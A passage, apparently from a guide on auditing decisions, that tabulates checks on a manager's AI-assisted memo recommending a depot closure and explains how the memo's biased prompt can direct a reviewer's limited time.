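| Trace each figure to a file | 40 minutes | No file supports the 10% | The running costs match the accounts but include a one-off repair |
| Rerun the code | 30 minutes | The code gives the total in the memo | The same repair |
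| Have an accountant from another division redo the analysis | 6 hours | Last year's costs were unusually high, and a smaller building might be cheaper | The customer's letter |
| Ask the sales team and ring the main customers | 3 hours | The letter, and a better estimate of lost business | Customers who leave without warning |
| Have the manager list what she checked and sign it | 20 minutes | Nobody has checked the 10% | Anything she wrongly believes she has confirmed |

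The total is 10 hours and 40 minutes. At £60 an hour, that would cost £640, less than a thousandth of the cost of closing the depot.

If the directors have only one hour of a reviewer's time before the vote, the prompt can help them decide how to use it. The prompt is worded in favour of closure, so the most likely errors are savings that are too high and losses that are too low. The running costs and the 10% are therefore the figures to suspect, and both are in fact wrong in that direction. The prompt doesn't ask for a list of assumptions, so the reviewer should look for numbers that no file supports. It also refers to "the attached files", and the sales director could notice from a list of them that the letter is missing. After ten minutes with a calculator, the reviewer could spend the remaining 50 on the sales team and the largest customer.

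The prompt is less useful for deciding which checks to skip. If it had been perfectly neutral, the directors might have become less careful, as Lijo's reviewer did when he told it that errors were rare. They can avoid this by agreeing on a minimum set of checks before they read the prompt, and using the prompt only to add more. The minimum set should include the call to the largest customer, because the model would have had no access to the letter however fairly the manager had asked.
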